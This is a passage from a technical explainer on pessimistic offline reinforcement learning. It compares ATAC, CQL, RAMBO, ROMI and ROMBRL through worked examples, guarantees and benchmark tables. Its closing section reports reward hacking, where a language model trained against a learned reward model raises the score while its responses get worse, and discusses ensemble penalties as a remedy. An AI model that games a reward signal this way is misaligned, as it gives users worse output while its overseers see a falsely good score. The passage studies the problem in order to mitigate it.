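At β = 0 the critic ignores the rewards and can make any departure from the data policy look bad, so the leader copies the data policy. For CQL without its fitting term, the best critic gives all actions the same value, so a policy trained on it could choose anything. Action B isn't in the data, so ATAC's critic can lower its value without penalty, and the leader avoids B at every β, provided that the critic's class allows B a lower value than A.

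The table assumes unlimited data without noise. With N records, Cheng and colleagues bound the possible loss relative to the data policy by

J(μ) − J(π̂) ≤ O( V√(d/N)/(1−γ) + βV²d/((1−γ)N) ) + ε_opt

where V is the largest possible return, d measures the size of the two function classes, and ε_opt is the leader's remaining optimisation error. The second term grows with β because a critic that fits the records too closely also fits their noise. If β is well chosen, a second theorem shows that ATAC can compete with any policy that the data cover well, with an error that shrinks as N^(−1/3). Halving that error takes eight times as much data.

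### ATAC's experiments

The practical version updates the critic 1,000 times faster than the policy, so that the critic stays close to its best reply to the policy. It also limits the size of the critic's weights, which Cheng and colleagues found crucial for stable training at every β. Critics are usually trained on targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic. On a hopper dataset, using only these targets made the fitting error diverge. Training half on them and half on targets from the critic itself kept training stable.

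Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 D4RL datasets. For each value of β, they trained ten agents from different random seeds and reported the median score. They picked the best β for each dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator that stands in for the real environment. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the stored experience of a partly trained agent.

| Dataset | Data policy | ATAC | CQL | COMBO |
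|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 48.6 | 73.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 32.6 | 56.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 27.1 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 55.1 |
| Half-cheetah, random actions | −0.1 | 3.9 | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| Robot hand with pen, expert | 105.7 | 136.2 | 107.0 | – |
| Robot hand with pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 37.5 | – |

ATAC beat CQL on 9 of the 12 locomotion datasets and COMBO on 6. It beat COMBO on 10 when Cheng and colleagues kept the best of nine saved checkpoints instead of the last one, but choosing a checkpoint this way also takes test runs in the simulator.

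ATAC's lead over CQL is less certain than it looks in the table. Cheng and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier publications. In an appendix, they ran ATAC on an older version of the locomotion datasets and compared it with the same CQL scores. On the older walker medium-replay data, ATAC scored 21.8 and CQL scored 32.6. Excluding the hopper data, which had a bug in that version, ATAC won on only three of eight datasets. Some of its lead in the main comparison may therefore come from the newer data.

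The guarantee was also less reliable in practice than in theory. On most datasets without human demonstrations, more than half of the policies saved during training beat the data policy, pooling all β values and seeds. But on the walker medium-replay data, at least 30% of the saved policies received almost no reward. On the expert data for hammering a nail, the median policy scored 60% below the data policy. These results include policies saved before training finished, and the theorem applies to a random mixture of all the policies from training, not to any single one.

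On the datasets built from human demonstrations, ATAC performed worse than the data policy at every β, as did the other offline methods. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a person's choices depend on more than the current state, so the policy class doesn't contain μ, which would break the assumption behind step 4.

### A leader that anticipates the critic

ATAC's policy update treats the critic as fixed, although the critic will respond to the change. In the example with A and C, the policy keeps moving towards C as long as the critic rates C above A. At β = 1, the two ratings become equal when the policy chooses C 52% of the time. A leader that took the critic's response into account would stop at 36%, the figure in the table above.

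Zhou and Qu (2023), in *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning*, give the leader this foresight. Their policy follows the total derivative of its objective, which includes the effect of a policy change on the critic's reply. Rajeswaran and colleagues left that part out to save computation. In Zhou and Qu's game, the leader maximises q(s₀,π), the critic's value for the policy at the starting state s₀. The follower minimises

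q(s₀,π) + β·max over τ of (E[τ(s,a)·(r + γq(s′,π) − q(s,a))])²

The follower averages the errors before squaring them. If an action can lead to several next states, the squared error of a single record includes that randomness, so even the true critic seems to fit badly. Averaging first cancels the randomness, but it can also cancel real errors of opposite sign, so the method searches over τ for a weighting of the records under which they don't cancel. ATAC instead subtracts the smallest squared error any critic in its class achieves. Its theorem about competing with other policies also requires that class to contain the update targets of all its critics.

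Zhou and Qu prove that training converges to a local solution of the game and that their bound on the policy's loss requires only that the critic class contain the true critics. But the follower's objective doesn't compare the policy with the recorded actions, so the data policy's score is no longer fixed at zero. At β = 0, the follower could give every policy the same lowest value, and the leader's objective would then not favor the data policy.

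In the example, foresight makes the policy more cautious, which lowers the real return from 1.52 to 1.36 because C really is better. Where the critic's pessimism is justified, the same caution would avoid a loss.

### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

CQL is still used regularly, often as a baseline. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pretrains policies with Cal-QL, a variant of CQL, before training them further on new data. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares CQL with IQL, a method that never evaluates actions outside the dataset. CQL generally did about as well as IQL and was significantly better in two environments, but it needed more computation.

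Methods in this family appear less often in comparisons on newer benchmarks. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes CQL in its comparison on D4RL's locomotion tasks. On the newer OGBench, it reuses published scores for ten methods, none of which is CQL, COMBO or ATAC. Many competing methods instead keep the policy close to the recorded actions. One of them, ReBRAC, can penalise unfamiliar actions in both the policy's objective and the critic's. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) sets the critic's penalty to zero because its effect is relatively marginal. However, ReBRAC's penalty is a fixed measure of distance from the recorded action, so this is weak evidence about a critic that trains against the policy.

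*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) illustrates a problem with judging such methods offline. It compares CQL with two methods that keep the policy near the recorded actions. An evaluation model fitted to logged data estimated CQL's long-term value at 23% above the existing policy's, compared with about 10% for the other two. But CQL's average immediate reward was 114% worse than the existing policy's, while the others stayed within 3%. Across CQL's five seeds, the change in immediate reward ranged from −226% to +17%. A policy can reasonably give up immediate reward for later gains, but the evaluation model is itself a learned critic, so a policy can exploit its errors.

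Rankings from published scores are also unreliable. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that many offline methods depend on extensive tuning in the real environment that their papers don't document, so their scores often aren't comparable. They also note that no method does well on every dataset. Cheng and colleagues tuned ATAC this way for its 2022 results, though they disclosed it. Choosing β takes about 500 test runs per dataset, with ten values of β, ten seeds and five runs per policy.

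### What takes the place of the uncertainty estimate

None of these critics needs a separate network for u, which is an advantage. The policy can't settle in a blind spot of a frozen estimator, because the critic keeps lowering the values of whatever actions the policy comes to prefer. But the function class and the weight on pessimism now determine how far an unfamiliar action's value can fall.

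If the critic could represent any function, B's value would fall to the lowest allowed, however safe B was. Suppose instead that the critic must be a straight line, with A at position 0 and B at position 1, and that its slope can't be steeper than W. Once the data fix A at 1.0, the lowest possible value for B is 1.0 − W, so W now acts like λu. If W is 0.5, B can't fall below 0.5, far above its true value of −2.0. If the critic's function class also forces the line to slope upwards, the critic can't rate B below A, and the policy chooses B. The true critic is then outside the class, so ATAC's guarantee no longer applies.

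Such limits are harder to see in neural networks. A network that treats action B much like action A can't lower B's value without also lowering A's, so the critic can fail to penalize B, just as a novelty estimator would if it classed B as familiar. ATAC's cap on the size of the weights also limits how far the critic can lower the values of such actions, although its purpose is to stabilize training.

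The weight on pessimism has to depend on how much information the data contain. CQL's penalty depends on how the policy's action frequencies compare with the data policy's, not on the number of records. In the example with A and C, the penalty would be the same for a thousand records as for a million, whereas a sensible uncertainty estimate would be smaller for the million. Kumar and colleagues' theory compensates by shrinking α in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so a hundred times as much data allows an α ten times smaller. A person or an automatic rule has to make that adjustment. The best β for ATAC ranged from 64 on many of the locomotion datasets to 0 on some of the robot-hand datasets. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* sets CQL's α to 1 for the robot-hand tasks and 5 for all the others.

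Even with a well-chosen weight, we can't tell whether an avoided action such as B was good, because the dataset would look the same either way. But ATAC can make trials in the real environment less risky. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with β = 0, which roughly copies the data policy, then raising β in small steps and testing each new policy until performance drops. In theory, none of these policies should be much worse than the data policy, and each test also records real outcomes that the critic can train on.

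## Training the dynamics model against the policy

The critics described so far directly lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Training the dynamics model to predict bad outcomes wherever the data don't rule them out can produce the same pessimism. A policy trained in such a model gains little by leaving the data. Unlike the model player in Rajeswaran and colleagues' game, this model is trained to lower the policy's return, and it gets no new data.

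### The worst model that fits the data

Uehara and Sun stated the problem in 2021. Their learner looks for the policy with the highest return in the worst model that still fits the data:

maximise over π: min over T in M of J(π,T)

J(π,T) is the return of policy π in the model T, and M is a set of plausible models. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned this into a practical algorithm. They define M around T̂, the model that fits the dataset best:

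M = all T with E_data[TV(T̂,T)²] ≤ ξ

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. ξ limits how far a model may differ from T̂.

The average in this constraint runs only over the recorded states and actions, so it doesn't restrict the model anywhere else. Suppose the dataset contains only action A, with a reward of 1.0, no reward can fall below −10, and ξ is 0.0001. The model may shift 1% of A's probability to the worst reward, which lowers the predicted reward of A to 0.89. For another action, B, the model can predict −10 without affecting the constraint. The policy therefore chooses A.

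The constraint loosens gradually as the data become sparser. The table shows how far the model could lower the prediction for a single pair with a recorded reward of 1.0 if it deviated from T̂ only at that pair.

| Share of the records | Largest distance allowed | Lowest predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | −10 |
| None | 1 | −10 |

Training the dynamics model against the policy works like an uncertainty penalty, but it has no novelty estimator for the policy to exploit. As with CQL, the amount of pessimism depends on each state-action pair's share of the dataset rather than its number of samples, so the user has to shrink ξ as the dataset grows.

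Rigter and colleagues restate Uehara and Sun's guarantee for the policy π̂ that solves the problem. With high probability, for any other policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ c·√(K·E)/(1−γ)²

Here J is the real return, c is a constant, and E stands for the error that comes from having a finite dataset. The coverage coefficient K is

K = max over T of E_π′[TV(T,T*)²] / E_data[TV(T,T*)²]

where T* is the true environment and T ranges over the models the designer allows. K is large if some allowed model is nearly right on the data but badly wrong where π′ goes. It is never larger than the biggest ratio between how often π′ visits a pair and how often the data contain it. If 20% of the records show action C, then K is at most 5 for a policy that always chooses C. If π′ always chooses B and the data lack B, K can be infinite, and the guarantee gives no bound.

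The guarantee requires the class of allowed models to contain the true environment. With high probability, M then contains it too, so the return in the worst model in M is a lower bound on the real return. To get such a bound, MOPO needs an estimator that is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action. MOPO and MOReL keep the fitted transitions for familiar state-action pairs and apply their pessimism through the reward, whereas the worst model can change where the agent ends up.

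A drawback is that the minimum ignores how likely each model is. In his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) warns that worst-case optimisation can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a highly unlikely one. If 99 of 100 plausible models predict that an action will turn out well and one predicts a disaster, the learner avoids the action.

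### The model as the adversary

Finding the worst model in M is hard because M contains infinitely many models. Rigter and colleagues adapted a procedure from robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017 for agents that can train in a simulator. The agent trains with an adversary that disturbs the environment, for example by pushing on the simulated robot. They take turns updating, with the agent trying to raise the return and the adversary trying to lower it. Later versions let the adversary add noise to the agent's actions or occasionally take control.

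In those methods the adversary is usually a second policy, but in RAMBO it is the model itself. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, and a model can assign probabilities to next states and rewards, so the standard method for making a policy's high-return actions more probable also works on a model. RAMBO reverses the sign of the update so that low-return outcomes become more probable.

The derivation starts from the value of a state in the model:

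V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} T(s′,r|s,a)·(r + γV(s′))

A change in the model's parameters affects V(s) in two ways. It changes the probabilities T directly, and it changes the value V(s′) of the next state. The second effect has the same form one step later, so repeating the argument gives a discounted sum of direct effects over all the states that the policy visits in the model. The gradient of T equals T times the gradient of log T, which turns the sum into an average that the designer can estimate by running the policy in the model. The result is

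∇V = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))·∇log T(s′,r|s,a)]

Subtracting Q(s,a) makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the average, because the probabilities always sum to one.

For example, suppose the model predicts a normally distributed reward for B with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the episode ends after B. A sampled reward of 4.0 is 1 better than expected, and its log-probability changes at a rate of +1 as the mean rises. A sampled reward of 2.0 is 1 worse than expected, and its log-probability changes at a rate of -1. Multiplying each sample's difference from the expected reward by its rate gives +1 in both cases, so raising the mean raises the policy's return. The adversarial update therefore lowers the mean.

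With this gradient alone, the model would lower every prediction, including those for recorded actions. RAMBO adds the usual loss for fitting a model to data:

minimise over T: κ·V − E_data[log T(s′,r|s,a)]

V is the policy's value in the model, and the adversarial weight κ (Rigter and colleagues call it λ) sets the weight on lowering V relative to fitting the data. Enforcing the constraint on M exactly would require adjusting κ until the constraint holds, but Rigter and colleagues found that a fixed value worked well. They also replaced the distance from T̂ with the likelihood of the data, which is simpler to compute. RAMBO therefore only approximates the problem that the guarantee covers.

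Suppose the standard deviation stays at 1. While the policy chooses A, the loss is lowest when the predicted mean for A is 1.0 − κ, or 0.9997 at κ = 0.0003. Nothing in the data counteracts the adversarial term at B, so the predicted mean for B keeps falling while the policy chooses B. For unfamiliar actions, κ therefore controls how quickly the model becomes pessimistic but doesn't limit how pessimistic it can get. With plain gradient descent, if κ is a hundred times smaller, lowering the predicted mean for B by the same amount takes a hundred times as many updates.

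RAMBO first fits an ensemble of seven networks to the dataset in the ordinary way and keeps the best five. It then repeats three steps 2,000 times:

1. The current policy runs in the model for two or five steps at a time, starting from recorded states.
2. The policy and the critic make 1,000 updates on batches that are half real and half simulated.
3. The model makes 1,000 updates on the combined loss, using the agent's critic to estimate V and Q.

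The critic trains the policy and also determines which outcomes count as bad in the model's training, so an error in the critic can distort the training of both.

### An illustration with one dimension

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in which the state is a single number and the reward equals the state. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the next state depends only on the action. The dataset contains actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of these is 0.3.

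An ordinary model fitted these data well and extrapolated that an action near 1 would lead to the best state. A policy trained in this model chose an action near 1, and its critic greatly overestimated the values. After 15 rounds of RAMBO, the model still predicted the recorded transitions accurately but predicted low states for actions outside the recorded range. The policy then chose an action of about 0.3.

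Rigter and colleagues compare RAMBO with COMBO, which applies its pessimism through the critic, on a similar problem with a single decision. The recorded actions fall into four narrow bands with average rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. Over 20 random seeds, RAMBO earned 1.49 on average, and COMBO earned 1.41 with the best of five settings. In the COMBO run they illustrate, the critic gave the actions between the bands very low values from the start, and the policy got stuck in the band worth 1.25. RAMBO's critic was too optimistic at first and became pessimistic gradually, which gave the policy time to reach the best band. However, RAMBO may take more rounds to find a good policy.

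In both problems κ was 0.03, a hundred times larger than the 0.0003 that Rigter and colleagues used on the benchmarks.

### Benchmark scores in 2022

On D4RL, RAMBO had the highest total over the 12 locomotion datasets at the time.

| Method | 12 locomotion datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| MOReL | 773.0 | 0.0 |
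| COMBO | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| CQL | 767.4 | 303.6 |
| MOPO | 413.4 | 0.0 |

For the first row, Rigter and colleagues ran three settings on each dataset and reported the one that scored best in the simulator. The second row uses a rule that needs no simulator tests and prefers settings whose critic gives low, stable values. With this rule, RAMBO leads MOReL by about 13 points, and the standard deviation of RAMBO's total is about 40.

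RAMBO did worse than most other methods on datasets that mix medium and expert data. In the maze tasks, where a four-legged robot receives a reward only for reaching the goal, all the model-based methods did badly. Rigter and colleagues suggest that these methods may be too aggressive and make the robot run into the walls.

### How much the adversary contributes

RAMBO also uses ordinary model-based methods, including an ensemble, short simulated runs from recorded states and batches that are half real data. To measure what the adversary adds, Rigter and colleagues set κ to zero and left everything else unchanged. The total locomotion score fell from 826.2 to 694.4.

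This comparison favors the adversary because one of the three settings had κ = 0, and that setting was best on 8 of the 18 datasets, four of them locomotion datasets. The total of 826.2 therefore includes the adversary only where it helped. A fairer comparison fixes the length of the simulated runs at five steps and uses the same κ for every dataset. Rigter and colleagues published the scores for this comparison, and the table averages them over each robot's four datasets.

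| Robot | κ = 0 | κ = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | 44.2 | 72.7 |
| Walker | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| Total over 12 datasets | 684.2 | 740.1 |

The gain is now 56 points instead of 132, and it comes almost entirely from the hopper. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the adversary raised the score from 36.7 to 93.5. It lowered the score on all four walker datasets, although scores there varied widely between seeds. The adversary can prevent model exploitation in some tasks, but these results don't show that it helps in general. Rigter and colleagues note that some datasets did best without it and suggest studying which problems need no pessimism.

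### Testing larger adversarial weights

The adversary may have no effect at a weight as small as 0.0003. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu et al., 2026) tested RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with κ at 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1.

On the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, the critic's values were about the same at 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1 they diverged to very large negative numbers. At 0.1 the gradient of the adversarial loss also exploded and training collapsed.

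The other eight datasets followed the same pattern. Weights up to 0.005 had almost no effect on the scores or the critic's values, while larger weights led to diverging values and poor performance. The gradient exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05, both hopper datasets, and on seven at 0.1. So none of the five weights tested gave RAMBO a moderate amount of pessimism.

Rigter and colleagues reported that a large κ could make training unstable, with extremely negative values, and that a small κ had no effect because the model changed too slowly. Even with κ at 0.0003, the critic diverged on three of their 18 datasets when the simulated runs were two steps long.

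The two papers report different effects from an adversarial loss weight of 0.0003. On the hopper medium-replay dataset, Rigter and colleagues' scores more than doubled, while Qiao and colleagues, who tested it along with eight other datasets, found almost no effect. Qiao and colleagues used another group's implementation of RAMBO and generally trained for one million steps, half as many as in the original. An adversary that changes the model slowly might need the extra steps, but neither paper tests this.

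Qiao and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. A fixed κ can't adjust when the model drifts too far from the data. The model's gradient also pushes it towards regions where the value drops sharply, which makes the next gradient larger. The shared critic probably makes this worse, because it learns low values from the model's pessimistic predictions, and those values then push the model towards even worse outcomes.

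In the worked example, the process would stop once B scores less than A, because the policy then leaves B and training no longer lowers B's score. A robot with continuous states and actions is rarely in a situation that exactly matches a recorded one, so training can almost always lower some score further.

### ROMI: the lowest value nearby

Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, limits how bad the predicted outcome can be. For each recorded transition, it considers the states within a distance ξ of the recorded next state s′ and finds the lowest value that the critic gives to any of them. The model should then predict next states whose average value matches that minimum:

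minimise over T: E_data[(E_T[V(ŝ′)] − min over s̃ within ξ of s′ of V(s̃))²]

In practice, ROMI adds noise to s′ to produce ten nearby states and takes the lowest value among them. Suppose the state is a single number, its value equals that number, and the recorded next state is 5. With ξ = 0.1 the target is 4.9, and with ξ = 1 it is 4.0. The target can't diverge to minus infinity unless the critic's values do.

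Qiao and colleagues derive this target from a maximin problem that replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They claim that the worst model within an average distance ξ gives exactly the same value as the critic's minimum within a radius ξ of the recorded next state. That isn't true for every critic. Suppose the recorded next state is 0, and the critic's value is 0 for states less than two units away and −10 for the rest. With ξ = 1, the lowest value within the radius is 0. But a model that moves to 2 half the time and otherwise stays at 0 has an average distance of 1 and an average value of −5. ROMI's target is therefore sometimes less pessimistic than the worst case in the maximin problem. The method can still work, but ξ is a looser measure of pessimism than the paper suggests.

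A model trained only to match the target values could predict states that look nothing like real ones. ROMI therefore trains the model by likelihood on the recorded transitions, each weighted between 0.5 and 2 by a second network. That network adjusts the weights to bring the resulting model closer to the pessimistic targets. When Qiao and colleagues removed the weighting and trained the model directly on the targets, its prediction errors grew and its scores fell on both datasets they tried.

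RAMBO applies its pessimism mostly outside the data, while ROMI sets pessimistic targets only for recorded states and actions and relies on the networks to generalise them. In the worked example, ROMI's loss does not include B, so B's predicted reward falls only if the network generalises the pessimism from A to B. A prediction of 3.0 might therefore remain.

Qiao and colleagues prove that the critic's values on simulated data stay close to the "true" values as long as the model's prediction error there is small. In the proof, the true values are those of the model that fits the dataset best. The result therefore limits how far ROMI can stray from that model but doesn't cover a blind spot, where that model is itself wrong.

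### ROMI's results

ROMI was stable over a much wider parameter range than RAMBO. When Qiao and colleagues varied ξ from 0.01 to 10 on two medium-expert datasets, the gradients stayed small. They report that each larger ξ gave clearly lower values on the half-cheetah data.

| Benchmark | RAMBO | ROMI | Best other method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 804.1 | 953.5 | 927.5 (Count-MORL) |
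| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 382.8 | 472.2 | 466.3 (CQL) |
| D4RL mazes, 6 datasets | 94.6 | 186.5 | 173.4 (MOBILE) |

Count-MORL and MOBILE are model-based methods that estimate uncertainty, the first from approximate counts of each state-action pair in the data. NeoRL's datasets come from cautious policies and cover fewer situations. ROMI improves on RAMBO by a large margin on all three benchmarks, but its lead over the other methods is small. On NeoRL, ROMI beats CQL by less than one point per dataset. The maze comparison includes only model-based methods. IQL, which uses no model, scored 378.0 on the same six maze datasets in Rigter and colleagues' 2022 tables, twice ROMI's total.

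ROMI also needs tuning. Qiao and colleagues tried four values of ξ per task and kept the one that performed best, which requires test runs in the simulator. Each round of training takes roughly a quarter longer than in RAMBO. Qiao and colleagues list the extra computation and the need to fix ξ before training as limitations.

The experiments don't isolate what ROMI's pessimism contributes, because no run removes only the pessimism. The ablation removes the weighting, and the smallest ξ tested is 0.01. That value worked best on five of the 12 locomotion datasets, namely all four walker datasets and the half-cheetah random dataset. Those five include all four locomotion datasets on which RAMBO did best with no adversary. This overlap suggests that the amount of pessimism needed depends more on the task and the data than on the method.

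### ROMBRL: a policy that anticipates the model

RAMBO, like ATAC, treats the policy's opponent as fixed during each policy update. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies Zhou and Qu's remedy, the total derivative, to a dynamics model. Its method, ROMBRL, makes the policy the leader and the model the follower.

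The model minimises

L = J + m·(D − ε)

J is the policy's return in the model, and D is the average divergence between the model and the best fit to the data. The multiplier m weights the constraint that D should not exceed ε. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the model's, the policy moves in the direction

∂J/∂θ − (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)ᵀ(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹(∂J/∂φ)

The first term is the ordinary policy update. The rest computes how the model's best response would shift if the policy changed, and how much that shift would lower the policy's return.

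For example, suppose the policy chooses action C with probability p and A otherwise. A's predicted reward stays at 1.0. C's reward in the data is 2.0, but the model can lower its prediction x for a penalty of m·(x − 2)²/2. With m fixed at 0.8, the model minimises the policy's expected reward plus this penalty by setting x = 2 − 1.25p. If the policy's updates treat x as fixed, p rises until x falls to 1.0, which happens at p = 0.8. If the updates account for the effect of p on x, the policy maximises 1 + p − 1.25p² and stops at p = 0.4.

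ROMBRL goes further by automatically adjusting m to keep D within a fixed limit, instead of penalizing every deviation at a fixed rate. The policy's update also accounts for the change in m. If the limit is ε = 0.125, x can fall no lower than 1.5. C is then better than A even in the worst case, so the policy always chooses C.

| Method | Probability of choosing C | Model's prediction for C | Return in the model | Real return |
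|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed m, policy ignores the reply | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Fixed m, policy anticipates the reply | 40% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Fixed limit on D | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With a fixed m, the model becomes more pessimistic about C as the policy relies on C more. In the first row, the policy's worst-case return is no better than it would get from A alone. A policy that anticipates the model's response gets a better worst-case return but, as in the ATAC example, a lower real return.

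Chen and colleagues compared the three types of update on the walker's medium dataset. Alternating updates did worst, anticipating the model with a fixed m helped only marginally, and the full method did much better. The example suggests one reason why the limit might matter more than foresight. But this is only one dataset, for the robot on which RAMBO's adversary lowered the scores. The comparison also has no version without an adversary, so it doesn't show whether an adversary is better than none.

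The exact update would require inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter of the model. Chen and colleagues approximate the update so that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They cite a theorem that such updates converge to a local solution of the game if they start close enough to it and the leader learns more slowly than the follower. In ROMBRL, the model learns fastest, then m, then the policy.

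### A disputed proof

Chen and colleagues also prove their own bound on the policy's loss, using the same coverage coefficient K as Uehara and Sun. In a footnote, they state that two lemmas in Uehara and Sun's analysis of a similar method, CPPO-LR, are incorrect. The footnote doesn't explain the error, and the preprint offers a competing bound, so the claim should count as unsettled until someone else confirms or refutes it.

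Even if the claim is correct, it may not affect RAMBO. The two lemmas are in a different appendix from the proof that Rigter and colleagues rely on for their lower bound, which concerns the total-variation constraint.

The choice of bound affects how much data the theory requires. In the bound that Rigter and colleagues restate, the explicit sampling term shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as much data. In Chen and colleagues' bound, the slowest term shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much.

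Their bound also assumes that the true environment lies within the limit ε. For continuous states, they show how to choose ε when the number of records at every recorded state and action grows without limit. A robot's dataset rarely contains the same state and action twice, so this result is little help in practice.

Three of ATAC's four authors worked on another practical approach to the maximin problem, ARMOR, which Bhardwaj and colleagues published in 2023.

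### Noisy robots and a fusion reactor

Chen and colleagues tested whether policies still work when the environment differs slightly from the one that produced the data. They trained on the ordinary D4RL datasets, then added random noise to the simulated robots' movements, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of each change in state. The table gives average scores over nine locomotion datasets.

| Method | No added noise | Added noise |
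|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL scored slightly lower than MOBILE without noise and clearly higher with it. RAMBO lost a fifth of its score under noise, more than MOBILE did, even though it trains against a worst-case model. That training protects against errors where the data are thin, but it doesn't address noise in familiar states.

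The size of the drops is uncertain because the other methods' noise-free scores come from a public code repository, while their noisy scores come from Chen and colleagues' own runs. On the walker's medium data, RAMBO scored 13.7 with noise. Without noise, Rigter and colleagues reported 86.9 and Qiao and colleagues reported 83.9. The 5% noise may have caused the whole difference, but differences in the code or the settings could have caused it too.

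The second test was to control a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields to produce nuclear fusion. The dataset had 111,305 transitions. Each policy had to make one property of the plasma follow a target over time, either its rotation, its density or β_N, a measure related to how economically the reactor would run. Scores are negative tracking errors, so values closer to zero are better.

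| Property | ROMBRL | CQL | EDAC | MOBILE | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β_N | −70.9 | −78.4 | −63.4 | −133.9 | −121.1 |
| Density | −60.0 | −87.3 | −112.5 | −75.0 | −81.3 |
| Rotation | −10.6 | −39.2 | −95.4 | −257.6 | −300.3 |
| Average | −47.1 | −68.3 | −90.4 | −155.5 | −167.6 |

ROMBRL had the best average, and RAMBO had the worst, behind CQL and EDAC, which use no dynamics model. RAMBO's rotation score had a standard deviation of 260 over three random seeds, so its exact rank is unreliable. Chen and colleagues call ROMBRL's advantage statistically significant because the differences are large compared with the spread between runs, but that ratio measures effect size, and three seeds per method is a small sample for a claim of significance.

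No policy controlled a real tokamak. An ensemble of networks trained on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, generated the dataset and also stood in for the real plasma in the tests. The results therefore show how well a policy trained in one learned model performs in another, and the tests would not reveal errors in the second model.

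## Training a second policy to find the penalty's errors

In ATAC and RAMBO, the opponent lowers scores wherever the policy goes. Designers can instead run a separate search for inputs that the estimator scores too highly. They add these inputs to the training data and retrain the estimator before training the policy that will be deployed. The search produces ordinary examples, so people can read them and discard the bad ones. But each example also needs a label, and in most of these methods nobody checks the label.

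### Searching by gradient ascent

The simplest search is gradient ascent, which doesn't need a policy. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies the same kind of design problem as Fannjiang and Listgarten. The dataset contains designs x with measured values y, and a model f predicts the value of new designs. Gradient ascent starts from a recorded design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises f fastest.

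Their method, COMs, takes 50 such steps from recorded designs throughout training. The search tends to end on designs whose values f overestimates. The model then trains on CQL's loss, with these designs in place of the policy's actions and the measured value y as the target. As in CQL, α sets the weight on pessimism.

After training, the search takes 50 steps from the best recorded design and proposes the result. Using 50 steps, as in training, keeps the final search in the region where training made the model pessimistic. Adversarial World Modeling also trains on altered inputs, but it reuses the recorded outcome as their label. COMs has no label for the designs its search finds and only lowers their scores.

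Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the average prediction for the found designs is no higher than their average true value. In practice they normalise the values and adjust α until the average prediction for the found designs is at most τ above that for the recorded ones, with τ = 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones. The resulting α isn't guaranteed to be large enough for the proof to apply. In the worked example with τ = 0.5, B's prediction falls from 3.0 and can stop at 1.5, which is still above A's 1.0 and far above B's true value of −2.0.

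Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven design tasks, scoring each method by the best of its 128 proposed designs. COMs came within one standard deviation of the top score on four tasks. Its average normalised score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary model and 0.852 for ascent on the mean of an ensemble. The gain came from the continuous tasks. COMs and plain ascent tied on a protein task, and plain ascent did slightly better on a short DNA task. In the same comparison, Fannjiang and Listgarten's reweighting lowered the superconductor score of CbAS from 0.503 to 0.421, the opposite of what they found in their own tests.

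### Ensembles of reward models as a penalty

A language model can also exploit a learned score. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. The language model then acts as the policy and is trained to raise that score, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting version. After a while, the score often keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

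In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) applied the uncertainty penalty to this problem. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. For example, suppose four models give a bad response 3.0 and the fifth gives it −1.0, while all five give a good response 1.5. The bad response wins on the mean, with 2.2. It loses under the other two rules, because its lowest score is −1.0 and its penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 0.92. If all five models gave the bad response 3.0, it would win under all three rules.

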